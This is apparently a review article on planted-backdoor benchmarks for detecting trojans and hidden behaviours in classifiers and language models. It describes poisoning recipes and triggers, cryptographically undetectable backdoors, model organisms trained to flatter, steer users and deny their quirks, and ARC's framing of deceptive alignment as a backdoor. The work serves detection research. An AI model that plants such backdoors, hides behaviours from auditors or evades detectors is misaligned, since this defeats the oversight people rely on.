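# Planted-backdoor benchmarks and the direction of detection research

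## Planted-backdoor benchmarks and the dispute over them

A backdoor (or trojan) in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a visual pattern or a whole kind of context. Ordinary testing misses it because the model behaves normally on other inputs. A detector is any method meant to identify whether a model has a backdoor, whether a given input triggers one, or what the hidden behaviour is. Researchers mostly make their own models for testing detectors. They plant backdoors in some, leave others clean, and score the detectors against the known answers. Such a collection of models is called a planted-backdoor benchmark. The dispute is over how informative a good score is, and whether pursuing good scores has pulled research toward methods that recognise signs of planting and would miss the same behaviour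 if it had arisen on its own.

### How a backdoor gets in

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 labelled film reviews and uses them to train a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative. She picks 300 at random, inserts the same odd word into each, say "quillon", and labels all 300 positive. Then she trains the model on all 10,000 in the usual way. The easiest way to fit the 300 altered examples is to learn that "quillon" means positive, while the other 9,700 teach the model to classify ordinary reviews correctly. A user who tests the model on clean reviews sees nothing wrong, but anyone who knows the word can add it to a negative review to make the model label that review positive.

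Here "quillon" is the trigger, the label "positive" is the target behaviour, and 3% is the poisoning rate. The data, the training objective and the settings together make up the planting recipe. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, use the same 3% as their default, and judge the result by two numbers: accuracy on clean inputs, and attack success rate, which is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that get the target label. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, write both aims into one formula for image classifiers. The attacker looks for model weights θ (and in some attacks the trigger as well) that minimise the average of

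ℓ(f_θ(x ⊕ r), t) + λ · ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

where x is an ordinary input with correct label y, x ⊕ r is that input with the trigger r mixed in, t is the target label, and ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. The left-hand term pushes the model toward the target whenever the trigger appears, the right-hand term keeps it accurate otherwise, and λ sets the balance. In ordinary training nobody writes down anything like the left-hand term, and a good deal of the dispute comes from that.

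The idea dates from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considered customers who outsource training to a company they cannot fully trust. Its backdoored street-sign classifier labeled a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed-limit sign, but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. Language models are no harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a denial-of-service backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

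### Why plant them at all

One reason to study backdoor detection is that a malicious trainer might plant a backdoor. The more relevant reason here is that a model might have hidden objectives that nobody put in. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, considers a system that behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is in training, and that would behave badly if it found clues that training was over. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor, with those clues as the trigger. The main difference, according to ARC, is that ordinary training produces the deceptive model without an adversary.

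Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a deception detector requires examples that can confidently be called deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks such examples. In one of their cases, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer but added narrative details, as in a short story. They find it unclear whether this was a lie or a piece of fiction. Planting a backdoor avoids some of this difficulty, because whoever planted it knows which models have it and what triggers it.

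The answer key settles only some of this, because it records what the researchers trained, not what now goes on inside the model. Suppose a model gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues compare this to an opossum playing dead, since it is a fixed response to a cue and probably not an attempt to make Alice believe anything. A detector that works on models like this would also work on a system that deceives with a purpose only if it transfers, meaning that it succeeds on hidden behaviours that nobody planted, or that someone planted in a way the detector's developers never saw. Smith and colleagues do not claim that transfer will fail, but they object that nobody can currently test for it in the case that matters.

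### Tasks and scores

"Backdoor detection" covers several tasks that are easy to confuse. A detector may have to decide whether a model contains a backdoor without being given a suspicious input, flag individual inputs that carry a trigger while the model runs, identify the hidden behaviour, or recover the trigger. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has a separate column for each task in its catalogue of defences.

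The distinction between flagging models and flagging inputs matters because a backdoor can be infeasible to detect one way and feasible the other. ARC describes a construction, based on cryptographic signatures, that hides a backdoor so that no practical computation can tell the altered model from an ordinary one, even with full access to the weights. If the model is smooth enough, a defender may still catch the same backdoor one input at a time by averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input. A method's failure to flag models is therefore weak evidence about whether it can flag inputs.

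When a detector judges whole models, its accuracy is usually the share of its verdicts that are correct, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. Many detectors output a suspicion score and flag a model if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. The same measures apply when a detector judges individual inputs.

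Yan and colleagues compute detection accuracy on backdoored models alone, so a detector that flags everything would score 100%. In an earlier version of the paper, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) also reported accuracy on clean models, using 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. PICCOLO, a detector that searches for a trigger capable of flipping the model's answers, correctly classified 81% of the backdoored models and 96% of the clean ones. A meta-classifier, which learns from the weight statistics of other clean and backdoored models, detected only 69% of the backdoored models but flagged none of the clean ones. Half of the 140 had backdoors, so overall accuracy was 88.5% for PICCOLO and 84.5% for the meta-classifier, though the meta-classifier could still be the better choice where false alarms are especially harmful.

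The comparison with clean models is easier to forget when testing language models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes ten attacks meant to elicit a hidden behaviour. Each attack generated 100 completions per model, which another language model judged. The judge flagged the behaviour at indistinguishable rates in models that had it and in controls that did not. Without the controls, a researcher could have mistaken the hits in the first group for detections.

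### From trigger words to hidden quirks

The older benchmarks test backdoor triggers in classifiers, and some are very large. Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 pairings of attack and defence and keep a public leaderboard. More recent work uses model organisms, which are language models that researchers train to show a chosen behaviour so that they can test methods on them. The behaviour is often more a quirk of character than a response to a secret word. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes models that flatter or subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and its models are also trained not to confess. One organism in *Telling FIBS* (2026) combines features of both kinds of benchmark. When the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, it responds to questions about computer chips by steering the user toward renting from a fictional cloud provider, and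 it denies doing so when asked. For free users, it behaves like the original model.

Findings from model organisms apply to trigger suites only with care, and vice versa. A review classifier has two labels, so a detector can try each as the target and search for a trigger that produces it, but nobody can list everything a chat model might secretly favour. A flattery quirk has hardly any trigger to recover, and the usual task with organisms is to name the behaviour, which is harder to score than a yes or no. If weight statistics stop working on classifiers when the recipe changes, that is at most a hint about tools for finding quirks. In both settings, though, it matters whether a detector succeeded by picking up the behaviour itself or traces of how it was planted.

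### The worry

An insertion artifact is a trace left by the planting recipe that the same behaviour would not leave if it arose in ordinary training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, look for one by running an organism and the model it was made from on thousands of general web passages. They average the difference between the two models' activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) and translate the result into words. If the words reveal the quirk even though the passages have nothing to do with it, the organism carries a signature one should not expect in a naturally trained model, and tools that read activations get an unfair advantage.

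Sometimes an artifact of training can't be separated from a hidden behaviour, even on inspection. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a model meant to have a hidden disposition to reward hack, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. The model's extra training was almost all on material related to grading. The paper concedes that this makes it hard to distinguish a hidden disposition to cheat from the effects of training on that subject.

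A detector whose success depends on insertion artifacts is an artifact-sensitive method. The worry is then a chain:

1. Scores on planted-backdoor benchmarks depend on insertion artifacts.
2. Rewarding high scores therefore favours artifact-sensitive methods.
3. This draws research effort away from methods that would transfer.

The argument that planted-backdoor benchmarks misdirect research could fail at any step. Scores might depend on artifacts of the planting, but researchers might give those scores little weight. Methods that detect artifacts might always score best without drawing researchers away from better approaches. Detecting artifacts is also useful if the threat is an attacker who poisons models, since a defender should look for traces of poisoning, at least until the attacker changes methods. The concern is strongest when a planted backdoor is used as a proxy for something that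 nobody planted.

ARC found a small version of this problem in purely theoretical work, with no leaderboard or prize involved. In its formal game, an attacker prepares an original function and a backdoored version that differs from it on a trigger, and the defender must decide whether a given input is that trigger. The rules draw the trigger at random because the defender could not win otherwise. One winning defence trains several new models on samples of the suspect function's answers and takes a majority vote. The samples will probably have missed the trigger, so if the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger. But a deceptive system's trigger would come from its own reasoning rather than a random draw, and retraining from scratch might produce the deception again. ARC writes that the strategy "appears to be exploiting the flaw in our analogy" between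 the game and the real problem.

### The reply

The discussion above treats the benchmark as a target, a score that researchers are rewarded for raising. It can also be used as a screen, to discard methods that score below a bar without giving credit for scores above it. The reply to the worry is that screening alone justifies the benchmark. A planted backdoor is close to the easiest case to detect, because it is certainly there, somebody knows the trigger, and, if the worry is right, it leaves extra traces. A method that cannot find one is unlikely to find anything subtler, and dropping it early can save years of further work.

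Someone can accept this reply about heeding failures and still believe every step in the chain, which is about rewarding passes. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether a benchmark remains a screen once people publish and rank scores. More realistic organisms may not settle that either. Wang and colleagues propose measures of how natural an organism is, but warn that these could also become unreliable once people optimise for them (Goodhart's law).

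The reply also depends on the premise that planted cases are easier for every method worth keeping, which Smith and colleagues give a reason to doubt. A detector might catch every instance of strategic deception and still miss a conditioned reflex, because the two may have little in common inside the model. That detector would fail a test on trigger-trained organisms, and anyone using the test as a screen would discard it. How much a failure should count against a method therefore depends on how likely good methods are to fail too.

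### Which evidence bears on what

Controlled experiments can show whether scores depend on artifacts. Researchers can keep the behaviour fixed and change the recipe, or keep the recipe and remove the behaviour, and see whether the score changes with the behaviour or the recipe. They can also check directly whether detection transfers to behaviours that nobody planted.

Whether rewards favour artifact-sensitive methods is better judged from competition records, by looking at what the winning entries measured and whether they still worked on models made some other way. Wu and colleagues describe the field as an arms race in which a new attack soon breaks any defence built on one assumption. That should weed out the more fragile methods, but only where somebody writes the new attack, which is itself another planted backdoor. Pang and colleagues point out that the attacks in TrojAI were fixed,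 so nobody could adapt them to the defences.

The reply depends on recorded cases in which a method failed on planted models and researchers then dropped it or changed course. Cases in which a method failed on planted models but later worked in a real case would weaken it. The claim about diverted effort is the hardest to test, because publications, funding and the choices of research groups show where the work went, but nobody can observe the research that would have happened without the benchmarks.

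## What a pass and a failure show, in probabilities

Defenders of screening hold that a benchmark can be worth having for what a failure shows, even if a pass shows little. Bayes' rule, which calculates the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence, shows when that is true. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose researchers have 100 new detection methods, and 20 of them would transfer to hidden behaviours that nobody planted. On a planted-backdoor benchmark, 18 of those 20 pass. So do 48 of the other 80, which get through by reading insertion artifacts. That makes 66 passes, and 18 of the 66 methods would transfer, or about 27%. Of the 34 methods that fail, only 2 would transfer, or about 6%. Written out with Bayes' rule, the figure for failures is

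P(transfers | fails) = P(fails | transfers) × P(transfers) / P(fails) = 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.34 ≈ 0.06

A pass raises the estimated probability that a method transfers from 20% to 27%, while a failure lowers it to 6%. A failure changes the estimate more because methods that don't transfer are four times as likely to fail as those that do (40% against 10%), whereas methods that transfer are only 1.5 times as likely to pass (90% against 60%). A laboratory that tests 100 methods and drops every one that fails avoids further work on 32 that don't transfer and loses two that do.

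A pass rate of 60% for methods that don't transfer is plausible because some tests are easy to pass for bad reasons. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that the reported results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models, where a detector can pass by flagging everything.

If failing a test counts against a method, passing it must count at least slightly in the method's favour, because the 27% and the 6%, weighted by how often each result occurs, must average to the original 20%. Giving no credit for high scores is therefore a decision about what to reward, and it has to be justified by its effect on research. If the only concern were that a pass is weak evidence, it would be better to test again with a different planting recipe. If the second recipe leaves unrelated artifacts and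 the pass rates are again 90% and 60%, a method that passes both tests has a 36% chance of transferring. If the second recipe leaves the same artifacts, the same methods pass again and the chance stays near 27%.

### The nearest published version

This calculation is a reconstruction. The closest published statement of the failure-side argument is a footnote by Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, a report on a contest to help people find trojans in image classifiers. They concede that not every real bug will resemble a trojan, but argue that trojans offer "a basic sanity check" for interpretability tools. Failing a sanity check usually matters more than passing it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), who had introduced the underlying benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, similarly cautioned that rediscovering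 planted trojans should not count as "a perfect or sufficient measure" of a tool's value, only as one way of gaining evidence about it.

In a 2026 critique of the alignment risk report on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research objects that the auditing games cited in the report, in which auditors look for a planted behaviour, failed to catch a model organism about as capable as Mythos. It also objects that the games do not clearly represent the actual assessment. The second objection somewhat weakens the first, because the less a game resembles the assessment, the less we can learn about the assessment from a miss in the game.

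A sanity check has to be easy for any tool that works. Casper and colleagues give one reason to expect trojans to be easy to find, which is that networks tend to learn them as particularly strong associations. But a strongly learned trojan can still be hard to find. Four of the twelve trojans in the 2023 benchmark respond to a change in the style of the whole image, such as a jellybean texture, and fire on 82% to 100% of the images that carry the trigger. Four others respond to an object that occurs naturally in the image, such as a fork, and fire only 31% to 43% of the time. Yet interpretability tools have helped people identify all the natural-object trojans, while the style trojans "remain elusive", as Casper and colleagues put it. They suggest that current tools may be bad at showing styles, that the triggers may be too hard for human crowdworkers to recognise from any picture, or both.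 If the triggers are too hard to recognise, the failure is only weak evidence about the tools.

### Two ways for failures to lose their value

The 6% figure depends on methods that transfer rarely failing and the others failing often. Either condition can give way.

Developers who can see the benchmark may adjust their methods until they pass. Suppose this raises the pass rate of the methods that don't transfer from 60% to 85%. Only 12 of those 80 now fail, along with the same 2 good ones, so a failure lowers the estimate only from 20% to about 14%. The screen also discards only 14 methods instead of 34, so it saves less work.

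More attempts alone do not have this effect. If every method got two independent tries at the original pass rates, 84% of the methods that don't transfer would pass at least once, as would 99% of those that do. A method that failed both times would have less than a 2% chance of transferring. Tuning makes a failure weaker evidence when it helps the methods that don't transfer more than it helps the ones that do. That is plausible if artifacts are easy to fit and good methods fail for reasons that no setting can fix. Also, if a developer tunes away a failure before publishing, nobody else can learn from it.

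The other condition does not hold if the test models are flawed. Suppose the flaws make 40% of the good methods fail, the same rate as for the rest. Then 8 good methods fail along with 32 others, and 8 out of 40 is 20%, the same as the estimate before the test. Neither a pass nor a failure changes that estimate, but a laboratory using the benchmark as a screen would throw away 40 methods, including 8 good ones. If the flaws made half of the good methods fail, a failure would slightly raise the chance that a method is good.

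| Illustrative case | Good methods that pass | Other methods that pass | Chance of transfer after a pass | Chance of transfer after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Tuning helps only the others | 90% | 85% | 21% | 14% |
| Flawed test models | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Worse test models | 50% | 60% | 17% | 24% |

The last two rows are the more serious ones for the reply, because flawed test models can make a failure misleading. Tuning can make a failure uninformative, but not misleading, as long as good methods still pass more often than the rest. Flaws may also create false passes. Basani, Tan and Li warn that auditing methods that fine-tune a model organism can unintentionally erase the deceptive behaviour under study, producing an "illusion of success".

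Everything so far treats a benchmark as pass or fail. Most benchmarks produce a number, and people rank methods by it.

### What the best of fifty looks like

Suppose a method's score is the sum of two independent quantities:

score = transferable skill + artifact sensitivity

Skill and artifact sensitivity are both normally distributed with mean zero. Skill has a standard deviation of 1 and artifact sensitivity a standard deviation of 2, so methods differ more in how well they read artifacts than in how well they would transfer. The variances add, so the score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or about 2.24.

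Now 50 teams enter and the highest score wins. The largest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected winning score is about 5.0. Skill accounts for one fifth of the variance in scores and artifact sensitivity for four fifths. The winner's expected lead over the average splits in the same proportion, with about 1.0 from skill and 4.0 from artifact sensitivity.

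Anyone who reads the winning score as a measure of skill will badly overestimate the method, even in a larger contest. With 500 entrants, the expected winning score rises to about 6.8, but only 1.4 of that is skill.

Still, nothing in this model harms research. Choosing the winner is better than picking a method at random, and the winner has above-average skill roughly six times out of seven. Choosing the most skilled of the 50 methods would be better still, since its skill is expected to be 2.25 above average, but nobody can observe skill directly. The contest doesn't change the methods, and readers would lose nothing by having the score if they discounted it properly.

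The harmless result depends on the two quantities being independent. If the methods that read artifacts best tended to have the least transferable skill, picking the winner would do less good. At a correlation of −0.5 the winner would have only average skill, and below that a random pick would be better. One reason to expect a negative correlation is that researchers who spend time fitting a detector to a benchmark's recipe have less time for other work. A prize may therefore change which methods get built, as well as which one gets picked.

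### When a misleading score does harm

Economists have a standard model of this problem, in which an employer can measure only part of a worker's job and has to decide how strongly to reward that part. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces the model with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the basic skills on the test. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 passing the answers to her class. Reading insertion artifacts is closer to her cheating than to drilling, because it can raise the score without improving even the skill the test was meant to measure.

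In the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task m and an unmeasured task u, and bears a cost that depends on both. The employer sees only a noisy signal of m and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to that signal. If the worker does some of each task, the best bonus rate has the same sign as

B_m − B_u × (C_mu / C_uu)

B_m and B_u are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C_uu is the rate at which the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C_mu is the rate at which it becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of the measured task. The ratio C_mu/C_uu is the amount of unmeasured effort that each unit of measured effort displaces. Even if m is measured perfectly, the employer should reward the measured task only if it is worth more than the work it displaces. If a month of benchmark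 work displaces half a month of work on transfer, rewarding the benchmark work makes sense only when that month is worth more than the lost half-month.

C_mu can also be negative, in which case effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly than its own value would justify. Anyone who believes that hunting for planted triggers teaches researchers how to find hidden behaviour in general is in effect claiming that C_mu is negative. The worry about benchmarks holds only if C_mu is positive and fairly large.

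Under stronger assumptions, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero. In their example, a client hires a builder to renovate a house and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless without some effort on those unmeasured qualities. The builder doesn't mind how the effort is divided and will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Any bonus for punctuality would then draw all of that effort to finishing on time, so the client should pay a fixed fee.

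The article is about pay, and applying it to detection research takes some care because no single employer sets the terms, though publications, prizes and grants act partly as bonuses. Researchers who care about transfer for its own sake would also resist a small reward more than the indifferent builder does. But there is an important similarity, since benchmark scores are easy to see and transfer mostly isn't. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer who can't measure a task can still encourage it by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. A screen does something like this, because once a method passes, researchers gain nothing from a higher score and can spend their time on other work. Their analysis also favours splitting jobs, so that one worker gets the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest, with weak ones. In detection research,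 some groups would compete on benchmarks while others studied transfer on secure funding.

All of this assumes that the measured task differs from the valuable one. The theory of undetectable backdoors gives a reason to think it does, because it shows how much any score depends on who planted the backdoors.

### What an unrestricted planter can hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, with which it can alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether the bank could ever find out, and prove two results of different strength.

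The more general result covers a bank that can only feed inputs to the model and read the outputs. The company can backdoor any model using a digital signature scheme, a cryptographic method for producing marks that anyone can verify but only the holder of a key can make. Without the key, no practical computation can find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

The other result covers a bank that has the training data and the complete model, including all its weights. The company follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm draws. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, and it applies to two simple kinds of model that learn on top of randomly drawn features. *Undetectable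 Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this excludes ordinary pre-trained models. The proof needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, which defines what a clean model looks like, and no such distribution is known for the weights of a pre-trained model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the earlier result to some deep networks and strengthens it, subject to three conditions. If the first layer compresses its input heavily, hardly any test could distinguish the backdoored model from the honest one, even with unlimited computing power.

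- The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

The backdoor is also unusual because it lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, rather than use a trigger to switch on a chosen behaviour. Other constructions work for arbitrary networks, including language models, but they rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs that is still far from practical.

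These theorems show that the planter's methods matter as much as the detector's, though none shows that a backdoor in today's language models is undetectable in practice. Pichler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from statistics, without cryptography. They consider a detector that must work whatever the clean data look like and whatever the attacker mixes into them, provided the two differ substantially. Unless the training set is enormous, some combination of clean data and attack will defeat the detector, even if it is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data. For images the size of those in MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, keeping errors to 10% would take at least 10^942 training examples. In a toy demonstration, they replace about half of a training set with backdoored examples, shifted so that the one quantity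 the detector checks keeps its usual distribution, and the detector fails to flag the change. They conclude that every working detector relies on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designers state it.

For benchmarks, this means the pass rates in the Bayes example depend on the restrictions on the planter as well as on the methods. If the planter could do anything, good methods would fail as often as bad ones, and a failure would show nothing, just as with flawed test models. A benchmark can work as a screen only if its makers restrict the planter. A high score then shows that the detector can find backdoors planted under those restrictions, which are partly responsible for the score.

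In many planted-backdoor benchmarks, the planter works only by adding poisoned examples to the training data, as in the film-review example with "quillon". Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a rule linking triggers to behaviour can't have cryptographic protection if it enters the model only through the labels of such examples. If training on labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it that way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depend on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the key was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when the key was drawn to make learning hard.

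So benchmarks built this way leave out the backdoors that the undetectability theorems cover, but the backdoors they include aren't necessarily easy to find. Kaneko's defender has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and Kaneko treats reconstructing the rule as separate from noticing that a backdoor exists. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour that arose in ordinary training would normally have no such examples.

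### Whether any restriction is realistic

ARC ran into the same difficulty in its theory. Its analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment treats the training process as the attacker. An unrestricted attacker always wins, so the theory has to restrict it somehow, but "any particular proxy constraint we impose on the adversary may be unrealistic".

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, sets out a formal game that shows how much can depend on one such choice. The attacker knows the defender's strategy and must pick the original function, which outputs 0 or 1, before the trigger is selected at random. The attacker then picks the backdoored version, which may disagree with the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored version with the trigger.

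The order of these steps matters a great deal. Suppose each available function returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing the original function, he could choose the one that returns 1 on the trigger, then use a function that returns 1 on some other random input as the backdoored version. In both cases the defender would see a function that returns 1 on one random input, along with an input on which it almost certainly returns 0, so he could only guess which case he was in.

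Under the actual rules, a defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time, provided ε is small compared with 1/d. The value d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. ARC considers a small ε reasonable for deceptive alignment, since a system that misbehaved more often would probably do so during training and have the behaviour trained away. ARC still has doubts about the random trigger and about retraining, and says that other ways of simplifying the model may favour deception too.

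A defender with realistic computing power does worse. Christiano and colleagues show that, under cryptographic assumptions, the attacker can win even with a random trigger if the functions can be any circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. ARC thinks it rather unlikely that ordinary training would happen to produce such a precise construction. It still takes the result seriously because trained networks are already largely opaque to the people who study them, and a looser kind of concealment is much easier to imagine.

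A defender who knew the secret key in the attacker's construction could easily tell the two functions apart. ARC takes this as a reason to study the training data and to watch the model during training, when the hidden behaviour first appears. It proposes an alternative game that would give the defender a record of the attacker's computation as a stand-in for the training history. Many detectors receive only the finished model, and a benchmark that provides only that can't show what they would gain from the training data and history.

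## What won the trojan-detection competitions

TrojAI is a benchmark of this kind. An entrant's program receives a trained model, with no record of its training, and estimates the probability that the model contains a trojan. TrojAI and a smaller 2022 contest show which methods score well when many teams compete to find planted backdoors. If rewarding high scores favours artifact-sensitive methods, those methods should be common among the winners. They might also win for other reasons, such as needing little compute, so the competition records are weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

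### How TrojAI made and scored its models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsors TrojAI. IARPA's *TrojAI* page describes users who want to check a completed AI system for deliberate sabotage before deploying it. One example is a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which an attacker could train to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

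The programme began in 2020 and ran as a series of rounds, each on one type of task, such as recognising traffic signs, judging the sentiment of a review or spotting malware. The organisers trained 19,264 models for these rounds and planted trojans in about half, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The models ranged from networks of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

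For an early image round, the organisers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, added a coloured polygon to some of the pictures, changed the labels of those pictures and trained a classifier on the result. The polygon could be meant to make the classifier mistake only one particular sign for another. To keep the classifier from reacting to the polygon on any sign, the organisers also put polygons on other signs and left those labels correct. Later triggers worked only in one part of the picture or only in one colour, and some were filters that tinted the whole image. In object detection, a trigger could make the model miss the object that carried it.

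Each round had a training set, a test set and a holdout set of models. Entrants could download the labelled training set. The test set stayed on servers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the submitted programs and posted their scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might have tuned their detectors to the test set by trial and error. The organisers kept the holdout set to check for this. In the entries they examined from one image round, detectors often did better on the training models than on the others, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. That rules out overfitting to the test set, but the holdout models usually came from the same generator as the rest, so the check would miss detectors that relied on traces of that generator.

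The original score was cross-entropy, a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the early rounds set a target of about half that. Giving a clean model a 90% chance of having a trojan scores 2.3, and giving it 99.9% scores 6.9, although both answers are the same mistake. Reese and colleagues report that teams soon learned to cap their probabilities and spent significant time calibrating them. This work improved scores without helping to tell trojaned models from clean ones, and the organisers eventually made AUROC the main measure.

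### Searching for the trigger

Most of the leading entries used one of two approaches, trigger inversion or weight analysis. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Suppose a suspect classifier recognises ten traffic signs. A basic version works as follows:

1. Choose one sign as the possible target label, and collect clean pictures of the other nine.
2. Add a patch to the pictures and compute how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's confidence in the target label.
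3. Change the patch in the direction that raises this confidence, while penalising large patches, and repeat until a small patch changes most of the answers.
4. Do the same for the other nine labels. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, that patch is probably a trigger.

If a trigger may affect only one type of sign, there are 90 pairs of source and target to search instead of ten labels. K-Arm, a detector from Purdue University, concentrates on the labels for which the patch is already small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier detectors. Text needs a further step because a detector can't change a word by a small amount. PICCOLO inserts an unknown word, represented by a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those probabilities.

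Reese and colleagues list this approach's results for twelve image, text and object-detection rounds between June 2020 and February 2023. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 or more in eleven of them, and they call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds. The approach also produces a candidate trigger, which anyone can add to an input to see what the model does. If the trigger works, the detector has found at least part of the hidden behaviour.

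Even so, the successful versions relied on knowledge of how the organisers planted trojans. ODSCAN, Purdue's detector for object-detection models, considered only polygonal patches, the shape the organisers used. TopoTrigger, from the research institute SRI International, measured the shape and colour of each recovered patch and how well it changed the model's answers. A classifier trained on labelled clean and trojaned models then used these measurements to decide whether the patch was a real trigger. The classifier's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

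The search can also depend on how the backdoor was planted. One TrojAI team found that the search works because of how a trojaned model's output changes around inputs that carry the trigger. When the team planted a backdoor in a way that changed this property, the backdoor still worked but the search no longer found it.

Detectors also lost points for flagging a clean model because of a flaw that nobody had planted. A small patch can often change a clean model's answer because it resembles something that normally distinguishes two classes. These "natural" trojans, which the programme also studied, may be real weaknesses. Purdue built a tool called Ex-Ray to filter them out. It compares the internal features that a suspicious patch changes with those that ordinarily separate the two classes, and dismisses the patch if they largely match. Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of one earlier scanner by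 17 to 41%. The contest therefore rewarded telling planted triggers from unplanted ones, which was sensible because the sponsor wanted to catch saboteurs. For someone using the contest as a proxy for behaviour that arises on its own, this scoring is direct evidence for the second step of the worry.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. A typical entry was a meta-classifier, like the one Yan and colleagues tested, that used simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest and average weights. The International Computer Science Institute, one of the contracted teams, reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 this way in five of the seven rounds it reported.

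Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether a linear classifier could separate clean models from trojaned ones using the models' weights as input. They used a separate classifier for each model architecture, so that the same position in the list of weights always referred to the same part of the network.

The organisers made most TrojAI models by fine-tuning, or further training, models that were already trained. Models of the same architecture usually started from the same public model. Huster and colleagues use this public model as a reference and subtract its weights from the suspect model's, which leaves only what the further training changed. For example, if a layer's three weights are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10 in the reference model and 0.52, −0.23 and 0.11 in the suspect model, subtraction leaves 0.02, −0.03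 and 0.01.

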